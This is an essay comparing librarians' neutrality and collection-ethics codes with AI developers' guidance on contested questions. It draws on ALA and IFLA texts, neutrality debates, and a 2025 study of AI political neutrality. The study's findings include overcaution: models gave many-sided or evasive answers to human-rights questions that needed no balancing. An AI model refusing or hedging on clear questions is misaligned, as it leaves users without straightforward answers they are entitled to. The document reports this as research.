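# Library Neutrality and Collection Ethics as a Guide for AI Assistants on Contested Questions

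## What librarians promise and what AI assistants are told to do

Library neutrality is the principle that librarians serve people of every opinion without favouring one side of their disputes. Collection ethics is the set of duties librarians have when they acquire, describe, keep and remove materials. American librarians have had written national rules on both since 1939. According to IFLA, the international federation of library associations, national associations in more than 60 countries have approved a code of ethics.

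AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about abortion, immigration, vaccines and the causes of wars, much as they might ask a librarian, and these people disagree with one another as a library's public does. The companies that make assistants have therefore had to write down how the programs should respond, and parts of this guidance look a lot like a librarian's code. How far librarians' rules can guide an assistant depends on what those rules contain and how similar the two kinds of work are.

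### Three jobs in a library

On disputed subjects, librarians mainly choose materials, describe them and answer questions. The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for librarians in the United States, expects every graduate of an accredited library degree to be able to do all three. ALA sets out these skills in its policy manual, which it last revised in June 2026.

Librarians call choosing materials "selection". It is part of a longer cycle of buying items, storing them and removing those the library no longer needs, which is called "de-selection". No library can afford or house everything, so selection leaves out most of what publishers print. To keep the choices from depending on one person's taste, ALA tells libraries to adopt a collection policy, a set of written rules for acquiring, keeping, removing and reviewing materials.

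Describing materials is less visible than choosing them. A cataloguer records each item's author, title and subject, and assigns a classification number that fixes its place on the shelf. A patron (library user) who searches by subject will find the books a cataloguer put under that subject and will probably miss the rest. The wording of a subject heading can also suggest an attitude to the subject. ALA expects graduates to recognise that cultural biases affect both how libraries describe materials and which ones they collect.

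Librarians call answering patrons' questions reference service. A patron's first question is often vaguer or narrower than the real need, so before searching, the librarian holds a short conversation, called a reference interview, to find out what that need is. ALA's list of reference skills includes finding, evaluating and synthesizing information from diverse sources, so reference work can involve much more than directing patrons to a shelf.

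Librarians have a good deal of power over what other people read. The ALA concedes in the preamble to its Code of Ethics that they "significantly influence or control" the selection, organization and spread of information. The codes are mostly an attempt to limit how librarians use that power.

### The American codes

ALA's best-known statement is the Library Bill of Rights, a professional association's policy with no legal force. ALA's governing council approved the first version on 19 June 1939, at a conference in San Francisco. A short history, ALA's *First Library Bill of Rights?*, traces it to a statement by Forrest Spaulding, a librarian at the Des Moines Public Library in Iowa. The 1939 text covered unbiased book selection, a balanced collection and open meeting rooms, and its preamble warned of "growing intolerance, suppression of free speech, and censorship" in many parts of the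 world.

Later in 1939 a number of American libraries banned John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, and ALA made Spaulding chairman of a special committee on censorship. Librarians had not always held the principle that they now treat as basic to the profession. Judith Krug, cited in the same history, described ALA's position in the 1920s and 1930s as "wavering": members voiced concern about censorship in 1924, 1929 and 1934, but not about the Nazi book burnings of 1933.

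The American Library Association (ALA) adopted its *Library Bill of Rights* in 1939 and has amended it six times, first in 1944 and most recently in January 2019, when its council added an article on privacy. Of the seven articles now in force, the second matters most for contested questions. Under it, libraries should provide material presenting "all points of view on current and historical issues", and should not remove or ban anything because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". Under the first article, libraries should not exclude a book because of its author's origin, background or views.

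The clause on all points of view applies to the collection as a whole, so no single book has to be balanced. A library can satisfy the article by holding both a socialist's history of the railways and a libertarian's, however one-sided each is.

Read literally, the clause also has no limit. ALA's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, a set of official explanations mostly rewritten in 2025, confirms that there are no qualifiers for viewpoint, origin or politics. On that reading, an astronomy shelf would need a book arguing that the earth is flat. ALA's guidance on evaluating collections makes this unlikely in practice, since it includes accuracy, currency, relevance and community interest among the legitimate reasons to include or remove an item. A promise of every viewpoint is in some tension with a test of accuracy, and the Library Bill of Rights itself has no rule for resolving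 it.

In the same interpretations, ALA says that offering access to a book does not mean agreeing with it. Libraries "do not support, endorse or promote" the ideas in their materials. This disclaimer matters because it allows a library to lend books that contradict each other without contradicting itself.

The Code of Ethics covers how library workers should behave. ALA adopted it in 1939 too, and amended it in 1981, 1995, 2008 and 2021. Two of its nine articles directly concern how a librarian should answer a question. In article 1, ALA's members promise "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". In article 7, they promise to distinguish their personal convictions from their professional duties and not to let their beliefs interfere with access to the library's resources. Article 7 requires professional reticence, meaning that librarians may have opinions but must keep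 them out of the service they give.

"Accurate" and "unbiased" usually go together, but they can conflict when the accurate answer favours one side of a political quarrel. ALA leaves such cases to judgment, since the Code's preamble describes its principles as a framework that cannot dictate conduct in particular situations. Article 9, added in 2021, also commits ALA's members to confronting inequity and oppression and to advancing "racial and social justice" in their libraries and communities. Many librarians see no conflict between that commitment and unbiased service, while others see an obvious one. Neither the Code nor the Library Bill of Rights contains the word "neutrality", and librarians have long disagreed over whether it describes what they do or ought to do.

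### The international code and its review

The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) had no such hesitation about the word. The fifth section of its code of ethics (IFLA, 2012) has "neutrality" in its heading and says librarians are "strictly committed to neutrality and an unbiased stance regarding collection, access and service". IFLA's reason is that neutrality leads to the most balanced collection and access a library can achieve. A critic could in principle test this justification by asking whether neutrality does lead to balance.

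The rest of the section is close to the American Code. Librarians separate their convictions from their duties and do not advance personal beliefs at the expense of neutrality. They have a right to free speech at work, as long as they remain neutral towards users. They also define and publish their policies for selecting, organizing and providing information, so outsiders can compare what a library does with what it promised.

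The code still rests on values. IFLA grounds it in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers freedom of opinion and expression, and calls librarianship a "value-rich" activity with social responsibilities. Librarians are to reject censorship by governments and by religious or civil bodies. A librarian who follows the code is therefore neutral in most arguments, but defends people's freedom to read both sides.

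Although the code uses the word "strictly", IFLA says in the preamble that it does not expect full compliance. It offers the code as guidance for individuals and a model for national associations, and accepts that the details will vary between societies.

IFLA is now reviewing the code. At the governing board's request in 2024, its advisory committee on freedom of access to information and freedom of expression began the review by surveying the profession. The survey aimed to learn how people use the code, whether its topics still matter and what it lacks (IFLA, 2025). Almost 700 people from around the world replied. According to IFLA's summary of the results, reprinted in *Now Available* (Price, 2025), respondents strongly agreed that the code's themes, including neutrality, remain important. They thought responsibilities had changed most over access to information, open access and intellectual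 property. They also stressed that codes should take account of local culture, and described a generally "soft" approach to enforcement.

The result shows real support for neutrality, but the amount is hard to measure. The summary reports it together with support for privacy, open access and good relations between colleagues, and a librarian who agrees that neutrality is a significant theme may still think the 2012 wording is wrong. The respondents were also willing to fill in a questionnaire about a code of ethics, so people who value such codes are probably overrepresented.

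The review has not yet produced a new text, so the 2012 text, with its strict commitment to neutrality, is still current. IFLA's committee is carrying out the review during 2026 and 2027, according to an August 2026 policy update from the Canadian Federation of Library Associations (CFLA-FCAB, 2026). The Canadian federation adopted IFLA's wording as its own code in 2018 and will decide after the review whether to revisit it.

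### What the makers of assistants have written

ALA has also recently issued guidance on AI, which American Libraries' *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026) presents as help for libraries writing their own AI policies. The rules for how an AI assistant should handle a disputed question come instead from the company that builds it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic, which makes Claude, intends it to have. On contested questions, the document compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should engage respectfully with a wide range of views, give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its view, Claude may politely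 decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for a position it does not hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise as their own.

The constitution limits this reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the earth, Claude should state the answer plainly, even to people who will not welcome it. This rule is more explicit than anything in the Library Bill of Rights, and an assistant needs it more because it has to write an answer where a library could stock two books. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust some of these defaults. A debating-practice service, for instance, might want one-sided arguments.

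Anthropic had described the same aim earlier in more political terms. As Fortune (2025) reported, a company blog post that November set out a standard of "political even-handedness", under which Claude should treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The post came out while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reported that Claude should make no political claims without proof and should avoid coming across as either conservative or liberal. The Decoder was sceptical about the motive. It pointed to language about respecting "traditional values and institutions" as a sign that Anthropic was adapting Claude to the politics of the day. That may be right, although a rule of equal treatment can be sound whatever prompted the company to publish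 it. (Anthropic released a test of the behaviour with the post. Such tests raise problems of their own.)

OpenAI's equivalent for the models behind ChatGPT is the Model Spec. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI told the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and to take an objective point of view by default. On a topic with several perspectives, the assistant was to describe the significant ones fairly, give particular attention to those that reliable sources support, and say clearly when a view contradicts well-established evidence.

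OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

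Honesty, the value closest to ALA's "accurate", means the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. Human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", which is close to ALA's position that everyone has the right to form their own opinions about what they read. Care includes following the relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection on context explains how past conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. Librarians would scrutinize that subsection, since both ALA and IFLA make it a professional duty to keep a patron's reading confidential.

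Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that OpenAI had dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. If he is right, the 2025 wording is still a reasonable guide to what OpenAI wants, though no longer to its exact terms. His main complaint was that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new worked examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases, which include most contested questions.

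These documents also work differently from a librarian's code. ALA and IFLA write for people, who argue about the code and sometimes ignore it, while Anthropic writes mainly for Claude and uses the text in training. On the page that carries *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic states that the content directly shapes Claude's behaviour and calls the document the final authority on its vision for the model. It also warns there that training is difficult and that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals. Anthropic does not promise that Claude will follow its constitution more closely than librarians follow their softly enforced codes, though one might expect that of a program trained on the text.

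### Matching the parts

An example shows how the two kinds of work line up. Suppose a woman wants to know whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs.

When a patron comes to a library with a question about the minimum wage, the staff have already done much of the work. Someone has spent part of the economics budget on books about labour markets, ideally by authors who disagree, and a cataloguer has filed them under a subject she is likely to search. At the desk, a librarian asks whether she needs the information for an essay, for a business or for deciding how to vote, then finds her two books and a page of government statistics. She takes them home and draws her own conclusion without hearing the librarian's opinion.

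If she asks an assistant, much of the work has also been done before her question arrives. A company has trained a language model on an enormous body of text, which includes many of the arguments in those books, and has then trained it further to answer questions as its constitution or Spec describes. The assistant may search the web and read a few pages before it writes her three or four paragraphs.

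In this comparison, the training data and the retrieved pages resemble a library's collection, and the reply resembles reference service. An assistant has no catalogue for the user to consult, so description happens within the reply, when the assistant chooses a term such as "living wage" or "wage mandate". The further training is something like a librarian's professional education, and the company's document is something like the profession's code.

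The analogy between libraries and AI assistants is loose in several places, starting with the collection. A library's books stay separate, so a patron can see who wrote each one and a librarian can withdraw one without touching the others. Training instead uses texts to adjust a very large set of numbers inside the model, and the texts do not remain there as items that anyone could browse. A company can leave a text out before training, but it has no simple way to remove the text's influence afterwards. Quantity also matters in a way that it does not in a library catalogue, where a minority view with one good book is about as easy to find as the majority view with fifty. An argument that appears on a million pages of training data will generally shape the model more than one that appears on ten.

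Retrieved pages are closer to a real collection, because each has an address, a date and an author whom the user can check. But a search engine ranked them for a single question from whatever was online, and no one selected them as a librarian would. This looks more like a reference librarian searching outside the library than a selector building a collection over years.

The assistant's reply differs from reference service mainly in whose words it contains. The librarian in the example hands over work with other people's names on the covers, which is why ALA can say that lending a book implies no agreement with it. An assistant writes new sentences that have no other author. The difference is partly one of degree, because a librarian who synthesizes sources for a patron, as ALA expects graduates to be able to do, also has to decide which findings to lead with and what to leave out. Such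 synthesis is one part of the librarian's work but nearly all of the assistant's.

It also changes what balance requires. A library following the Library Bill of Rights can spread all points of view across thousands of books, while an assistant has a few hundred words. But the woman can ask for the best case against the answer she has just read, or for the studies behind it. After several such questions, she has something closer to the range of a library shelf, though the same assistant wrote all of it.

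Article 7 of the ALA's Code is perhaps the hardest rule to apply to an AI assistant. It assumes that a librarian formed her convictions somewhere else, at home or in church or through politics, and puts them aside at work. But any leanings an assistant has came from the same training that taught it to do the job.

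## What neutrality means and why librarians dispute it

Many librarians would call the professional reticence of Article 7 "neutrality", while others want the profession to stop using the word. Their dispute is hard to judge because ALA has never defined the term. ALA's *Final Report from the Intellectual Freedom and Social Justice Working Group* (2022) says that the group looked for a definition and found the word missing even from the glossary and index of ALA's *Intellectual Freedom Manual*. Librarians have used it to mean at least four different things.

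### Four meanings of the word

In its weakest sense, neutrality means equal service, so a library treats every patron alike, whoever they are and whatever they believe. Viewpoint neutrality also requires the library to favour no side of a dispute in what it buys, displays or says. Some people take neutrality to mean that a library acts on no values at all. Others take it to mean equal effects, so that whatever the library does helps or hurts every side by the same amount.

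Suppose a town library sets up a display before a mayoral election. Equal service is easy, because supporters of every candidate can read the material, ask for help and book a meeting room on the same terms. Viewpoint neutrality is harder. The staff must give the candidates comparable space and decide whether one with forty supporters gets as much as the sitting mayor, though anyone who looks at the display can judge how well they did. The library is not value-neutral, because the display assumes that people should vote and should know something before they do. Nobody can promise equal effects. Even a fair display may help an unknown challenger more than a mayor whose record everyone knows, and the librarian will probably never find out whether it did.

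Now suppose the same library publishes a statement defending racial equality. This is consistent with equal service and partly follows from it, since a library that turned Black people away, as many in the American South once did, plainly failed to provide equal service. The library also still serves patrons who believe in white supremacy. But the statement favours a viewpoint, because the library is telling people who reject racial equality that they are wrong. The library is also acting on a value, and it hopes its statement will help one side more than the other. It can limit the damage to viewpoint neutrality by defending only the principle and stocking books for and against disputed policies such as affirmative action.

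One librarian may therefore say that libraries are neutral and another that they cannot be, and both may be right, as happened at ALA's best-known debate on the subject.

### The 2018 debate

At ALA's 2018 midwinter meeting in Denver, ALA president Jim Neal asked two speakers to argue for neutrality and two against, with a panel of four to respond. American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018) printed edited versions of their remarks.

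James LaRue, who directed ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom, defended a narrow form of neutrality, in which libraries do not deny people access because of their backgrounds or beliefs. He applied this to service, rooms and collections. For example, a library that lets Democrats use its meeting room cannot refuse Republicans. When a librarian asked whether she must give a patron the contact details of a hate group, LaRue said yes. He argued that public librarians are government officials, and that once officials decide which groups count as hate groups, the public will rightly stop trusting them. He allowed limits on behaviour, such as shouting at or punching other patrons, but none on belief.

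Em Claire Knowles, a dean at the Simmons library school, also defended neutrality but treated it as something librarians have to keep working at. Librarians "cannot check their opinions, priorities, and passions at the door", she said, so a library should have people of differing opinions write its policies. She called active neutrality the first rung on a ladder to advocacy and social justice, and she did not want librarians to be indifferent to injustice.

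Chris Bourg, who ran the libraries at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the dictionary definition of neutrality, which is not taking sides. She argued that even having a library takes a side, because a community that pays for shared books has decided how to spend its money. Offering a collection with many points of view takes a side too. Bourg cited a 2016 survey in which 51% of Americans favoured removing from their public library a book by a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States. The figure was 35% for a book arguing that Black people are inferior and 17% for books by a gay man. Whether a library keeps or removes such a book, it sides with one group of its patrons against another. She also pointed out that more than 85% of librarians were white, compared with 63% of the country, and she did not think this had happened by chance.

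David Lankes, director of the library school at the University of South Carolina, argued from examples of library work. He said that a poor child needs more help with reading than a college-educated adult, and that a librarian who gives that help is not treating everyone the same. Lankes had also seen libraries include white supremacists in public conversations about racism, and said they did so to counter those ideas directly, not out of neutrality.

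Most of the panel sided with the critics. Emily Drabinski, an instruction librarian at Long Island University, said that money and shelf space force choices, since a library that buys 45 copies of *Fire and Fury*, a bestseller about the Trump White House, cannot spend that money on poetry. Emily Knox, of the University of Illinois, said that a library that declines to support Black Lives Matter has still made a decision, usually in favour of the status quo. Kelvin Watson, who directed a county library system in Florida, opposed any suppression of ideas but thought that claims of neutrality let librarians avoid responsibility. Kathleen de la Peña McCook, of the University of South Florida, raised a different problem, which is that a library cannot show both sides to people who never come in. A repairman who saw her Hillary Clinton signs told her that he was "a deplorable" and that libraries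 were not for people like him.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "neutrality". Bourg showed that a library cannot be free of values, but LaRue had never said that it could. By neutrality he meant not turning people away, which he clearly regarded as a value worth defending. They did disagree about people whose views deny the dignity of others. Bourg thought that giving such people space lends them the library's legitimacy, while LaRue wanted everyone to be included. In the same year, ALA approved changes to its meeting room guidance that explicitly allowed hate groups to use the rooms, which set off a major dispute, according to Popowich in *The problem of neutrality and intellectual freedom*.

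### The 2021 resolution and the replies to it

On 25 January 2021, the ALA council went much further than ALA's debaters had. Its *Resolution to Condemn White Supremacy and Fascism as Antithetical to Library Work* stated that libraries had upheld white supremacy, actively through discrimination and passively through "a misplaced emphasis on neutrality". The council apologized for past and current harm and told a working group to review "neutrality rhetoric" and find alternatives.

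The group's first proposal, in June 2021, was "radical empathy". The phrase comes from the writer Terri Givens, who uses it to mean understanding other people's pain and also examining where one's own biases come from. According to the proposal, which ALA (2021) included in a committee report, anyone who stays neutral where power is unequal supports the inequality, and library workers should put the safety and needs of marginalized people ahead of the comfort of privileged people. At the same conference, the council added Article 9, on racial and social justice, to the Code of Ethics. The vote was unanimous, according to ALA (2021). The working group later added two more candidates, both borrowed from medicine. Trauma-informed response means designing services so that they do not revive people's past traumas, and cultural humility is a habit of questioning one's own assumptions about other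 people's cultures.

HxLibraries, a network of librarians who campaign for a wider range of opinion in the profession, replied in May 2022 with an open letter, *Against “Radical Empathy” as a Core Professional Principle*. The signatories conceded that every part of library work involves values, from choosing books to siting the building. They saw this as the reason for neutrality, since librarians who know they have values should take care not to impose them. They objected to empathy mainly because it is an emotion that people feel more strongly for those who resemble them, which makes it a poor basis for an institution's rules. They also predicted that if librarians openly gave up neutrality, conservative legislators would ask why taxpayers should fund libraries.

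Notes from the working group's webinars that spring show how differently librarians use the word. One participant complained that people in Louisiana were twisting "neutrality" to justify discrimination against LGBTQ people. Another answered that they had often used neutrality to resist attempts to censor LGBTQ books. A third described a library that cancelled a scheduled drag queen story hour to "stay neutral". If that library lends its rooms for other people's story hours, the cancellation violated both equal service and viewpoint neutrality. The staff seem to have meant that they wanted to avoid controversy, which is a different aim from neutrality and often conflicts with it.

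The working group admitted in its final report in July 2022 that it had reached no consensus on how to replace neutrality, or even on whether ALA should define it. The group asked ALA to keep exploring the three alternatives, to accept that no single approach suits every community, and above all not to set the report aside.

The argument had meanwhile reached the national press. The conservative commentator Stanley Kurtz called in the *New York Times* for libraries to become a "neutral sphere above the fray" again, and *Publishers Weekly*'s *Once More for Those in the Back* (2022) replied that libraries had never been one.

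In early 2025 a contributor to HxLibraries checked the five sources that ALA's council had cited for its charge about white supremacy. One was an essay in which Em Claire Knowles defended neutrality, as she did in Denver. Another was a qualitative study that found librarians were confused about what neutrality means but found no link to white supremacy. A third, on race in library scholarship, barely mentioned neutrality. Only two of the five authors made the charge, and in the contributor's view neither offered evidence for it. This criticism of the drafting is fair but a little harsh, because the same sentence of the resolution also accuses libraries of active discrimination, and some of the sources may have been cited to support that. Poor citations also do not make the charge false. The contributor acknowledged that it would be extremely hard to test whether a professional principle has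 strengthened a racial ideology.

In *Clarifying Intellectual Freedom, Neutrality, and Professional Expertise to Better Defend Libraries*, Jaeger and Jennings-Roche (2025) criticize neutrality for a different reason, arguing that it leaves librarians unable to defend themselves. By their account, ALA's founders in 1876 thought most readers incapable of choosing their own books, and the early library associations issued lists of titles to stock. The Library Bill of Rights ended that, and at first neutrality meant only that a collection should contain many perspectives. Librarians then applied neutrality to their own conduct, coming to believe that they should not influence a patron's opinion and, in time, that they should not claim to know which sources are reliable. Now that campaigners want books removed, librarians who have disclaimed expertise in judging books struggle to explain why their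 judgment should count for more than a campaigner's.

Jaeger and Jennings-Roche call neutrality "a massive self-inflicted wound", but they accept two limited forms of it: a collection with many viewpoints, and a refusal to endorse candidates in elections. Most defenders of neutrality want little more than that. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche object to libraries staying silent about their own interests and about which information is accurate. An assistant could fail in the same way if its makers took neutrality to mean never calling a source unreliable.

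Both sides have since hardened their positions. In *Reviving Library Neutrality*, a post on the US Department of Education's website, one librarian complained that library degree programmes now teach that neutrality endorses oppression. *The quiet radicalization of the American library*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner after December 2025, accused ALA's leaders of treating libraries as vehicles for activism. On the other side, the ALA Social Responsibilities Round Table marked ALA's 150th anniversary in 2026 by praising members who had refused to stay out of politics. They include E.J. Josey, who challenged the segregated library associations of some states. His example is less of a problem for defenders of neutrality than it may seem, because he was demanding equal treatment for librarians, which parallels equal service to patrons.

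### The critics' argument, step by step

Many of the critics belong to critical librarianship, a movement that studies how library practices reflect and reinforce unequal power. They vary a good deal in how much they want to change. The open letter quotes a 2019 book by Sam Popowich, who thought librarians might have to "intervene explicitly in the intellectual and cultural lives" of other citizens, but few of the speakers in Denver asked for anything like that. The critics share an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

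The first premise is that every choice applies values. Drabinski's budget and Bourg's disputed books both support it, and hardly anyone denies it. It rules out a library without values, but it does not rule out viewpoint neutrality or equal service, so it proves less than some critics think. A football referee applies values such as fair play in every decision, and those values are why she does not favour the home team. Similarly, a librarian can stock books with many viewpoints because she values open debate.

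The second premise is that treating unequal parties alike preserves the inequality between them. This is often true of services. A library that asks everyone for proof of address keeps out people who have no home. Several participants in ALA's webinars wanted to drop fines and identification checks for such reasons. But equal treatment can also reduce an inequality, as it did when segregated libraries began to admit Black patrons on the same terms as white ones. Watson made a related point in Denver, even while criticizing neutrality: access to information on diversity had helped move ideas from the fringe to the centre. It also isn't always obvious which party is weaker. A religious conservative may belong to the majority in her town and to a small minority at her university, and a librarian who wants to favour the weaker side has to decide which counts.

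The critics conclude from these premises that a neutral librarian takes a side. They are right if "taking a side" means having unequal effects, but in that sense everyone who acts takes a side. The premises don't show that she favours a viewpoint, because a person can apply a rule evenly without wanting the side that benefits to win. The argument also leaves open which side a librarian should take once she gives up neutrality, and librarians who disagree about politics would choose differently.

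The critics are more convincing when they attack neutrality as an excuse for doing nothing. Doing nothing is a decision with consequences, as Knox said, and a librarian who calls it neutral still has to defend it. Commenters on an article in The Scholarly Kitchen, a website about scholarly publishing, quoted Desmond Tutu's remark that whoever stays neutral in the face of injustice has chosen the oppressor's side. Rick Anderson, who wrote the article, replied that bias can create injustice too.

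### Neutral about what?

Anderson, university librarian at Brigham Young University, thinks the Denver speakers were answering different questions. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of “Neutrality”*, first published in 2022 and reissued in 2024, he argues that we must ask what a library is supposed to be neutral about before we can say whether it is neutral. Libraries openly favour literacy, privacy and racial diversity, but they must not favour a candidate for office. Anderson notes that a library can favour a candidate without endorsing one, by buying only the books that flatter that candidate or by sending staff a message of sympathy after an election.

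Anderson finds that a rule of taking positions on broad principles and staying neutral on narrower political questions does not work for libraries, because people who share a principle disagree about what falls under it. Nearly everyone opposes child abuse, but some parents think smacking a child is abuse and others think it is ordinary discipline. A library can stock books on both sides of that question without being neutral about child abuse. Likewise, almost nobody will say that racism is good, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular book is racist.

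This is useful advice for an assistant. It can plainly answer a user who asks whether racism is wrong, but when asked whether a certain immigration law is racist, it should explain how people on each side understand the word. But Anderson does not say who should decide which questions belong in which group, and he admits it is sometimes hard to tell whether neutrality is the right stance.

Dudley and Wright (2022), in *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice*, offer a more systematic answer. Both are librarians at Canadian universities, and both signed the open letter. They borrow four dimensions of neutrality from the study of mediation, where a neutral person has to help people who are already in conflict:

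- Value neutrality concerns the practitioner's own values. In one version she believes that she is purely objective and has no values that could affect her work. In the other she knows that she has values and adopts practices to avoid imposing them.
- Stakeholder neutrality means treating everyone with an interest in the matter equally, without favouritism or hostility.
- Process neutrality means giving everyone the same information and the same chance to take part.
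- Goal neutrality means leaving people to reach their own conclusions, without steering them.

Dudley and Wright illustrate the dimensions with town planning. The expert planners of the post-war years thought they were objective, did little to consult residents and imposed the plans they judged best, so they met only the first version of value neutrality. A planner who brings residents together to negotiate a plan can also meet the second version and the other three dimensions. Dudley and Wright want librarians to resemble this second planner, with one exception: librarians should give everyone equal access to materials but adjust their services to each person's needs, so Lankes's poor child still gets extra help. They also don't want libraries to be neutral about evidence. A library should represent evolutionary biology well, and intelligent design only enough for readers to learn what it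 claims and how little evidence supports it.

Dudley and Wright also rewrote Article 9, in which ALA's members promise to advance racial and social justice. In their version, members promise to remove barriers that keep people from using the library, which is a smaller promise and easier for a library to keep.

According to Dudley and Wright, virtually all critics of neutrality have mistaken the modest, self-aware version of value neutrality for the arrogant one. This seems too strong, because Knox and Lankes were complaining about effects, and a modest librarian who follows fair procedures can still end up with an unfair result. But the distinction does answer the common argument that librarians cannot be neutral because they have opinions. It also suggests that the makers of an AI assistant should not claim it has no leanings, but can aim for one that lets users reach their own conclusions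 whatever its leanings are.

### The same argument about AI

AI researchers have a very similar dispute. In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Like the librarians who dispute neutrality, they say that the ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that a moderate position between left and right is still political, and that nobody can verify that a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

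Their technical reasons have no real parallel in libraries. The people who wrote a model's training data and the people who rate its answers during further training have political opinions. A model also chooses its words partly by chance, so it could be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

As with the librarians' objections, several of these points count only against the idea that a system could have no values or affect all sides equally. Fisher and colleagues concede that a more limited neutrality, in which nobody justifies a rule by claiming that one way of life is superior, may be possible for those who accept the values behind it. The technical points do apply to viewpoint neutrality, but they show only that it will be imperfect, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a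 matter of degree", Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. They rate each on utility, safety, clarity, fairness between viewpoints, and user agency, meaning the user's control over the information she gets.

In the table, M(x) is the system's reply to a question x, y* is the answer the user wants, each numbered y is a viewpoint, and k is a chosen threshold. K and L are different sets of facts about the user. The letters b and B stand for descriptions of bias.

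| Level | Technique | Formal definition | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refusal | M(x) = ∅ (no answer) | Utility, user agency |
| Reply | Avoidance | distance between M(x) and y* > k | Clarity, user agency |
| Reply | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Safety, clarity |
| Reply | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | User agency |
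| System | Reflective neutrality | user with bias j gets system Mⱼ | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Mᵢ published with B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | variance of M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x) > k | Safety, clarity |

Refusal is the simplest technique for a single reply. It keeps out slanted content, but the user learns nothing, and a member of a minority who asks about her legal rights may be worse off. A system that refuses questions from only one side is biased even if each refusal looks neutral. Another technique is avoidance, where the system offers something related instead. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the system might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. This will annoy most people, but a more relevant fact can mislead them. If the system mentions that schools now get 30%, some users will take that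 as a recommendation.

Reasonable pluralism, in which the system sets out all the reasonable viewpoints, is the closest to the Library Bill of Rights, but it is also the hardest to fit into a few paragraphs. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a weak position can look as credible as a strong one when they appear side by side. Output transparency allows the system to take a side as long as it tells the user so. This is honest, but the disclosure does not undo the answer's influence on the user.

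Fisher and colleagues also decided which of these techniques suited each kind of question, then checked which ones several models used. They judged that questions about universal human rights needed no balancing, for much the same reason that a library can defend racial equality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a many-sided answer to 68.8% of those questions and avoided another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. These models are long out of date. The exact figures are also not very reliable, because GPT-4o, one of the models tested, did the labelling, and agreement in a small human check was only 75%. They do show that a developer can overdo neutrality by applying it to questions that do not call for it.

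Uniform neutrality means that a whole system gives the same answer to everyone who asks and treats comparable subjects alike. A person in a conservative state and one in a liberal state should get equally good help with registering to vote, and a system that expresses feelings about Trump should express similar ones about Obama. Engineers can test for this kind of equal service. Its ratings fall short only on user agency, because it rules out tailoring an answer to someone who wants that. But it guarantees less than those ratings suggest, since a system can give everyone the same slanted answer.

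Under reflective neutrality, by contrast, the system mirrors each user's own bias. Fisher and colleagues took the name from therapists, who repeat a patient's thoughts back without judging them. Users get what they want but may seldom meet an opposing view, and the developer has to store and run many versions of the system. Few librarians would call this neutrality, since it amounts to handing each patron the books she already agrees with. System transparency means publishing what is known about a system's leanings and where they come from, perhaps in a "political nutrition label" modelled on food labels. It helps people choose a system, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can sway even users who know about the bias.

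Under the last technique, neutrality comes from the range of systems on the market, and no single system has to be neutral. If many systems with different leanings compete, people can compare them, as they might read several newspapers. In 2025 Fisher and colleagues thought such a market did not yet exist, because most models leaned the same way. They also warned that contradictory answers could confuse people, that not every group can afford to build a system, and that some of the new systems would spread misinformation. A library provides this diversity in one building, where a patron can find an opposing book nearby on the shelf. An AI user would have to know that another assistant leans differently, then open it and ask again.

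## Selecting sources and censoring them

A patron can find the opposing book nearby only if a librarian bought it. Every library lacks books that some of its patrons want, and those patrons sometimes accuse the librarian of censorship. Librarians usually reply that they were selecting. The best-known attempt to explain the difference is *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), by the American librarian Lester Asheim.

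### Asheim's distinction

Asheim begins by conceding that selection can have the same effect on a patron as censorship. He imagines a patron who cannot get James Joyce's novel *Ulysses* from the library because customs officers kept it out of the country, a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. Librarians use the word "selection" only for their own decision.

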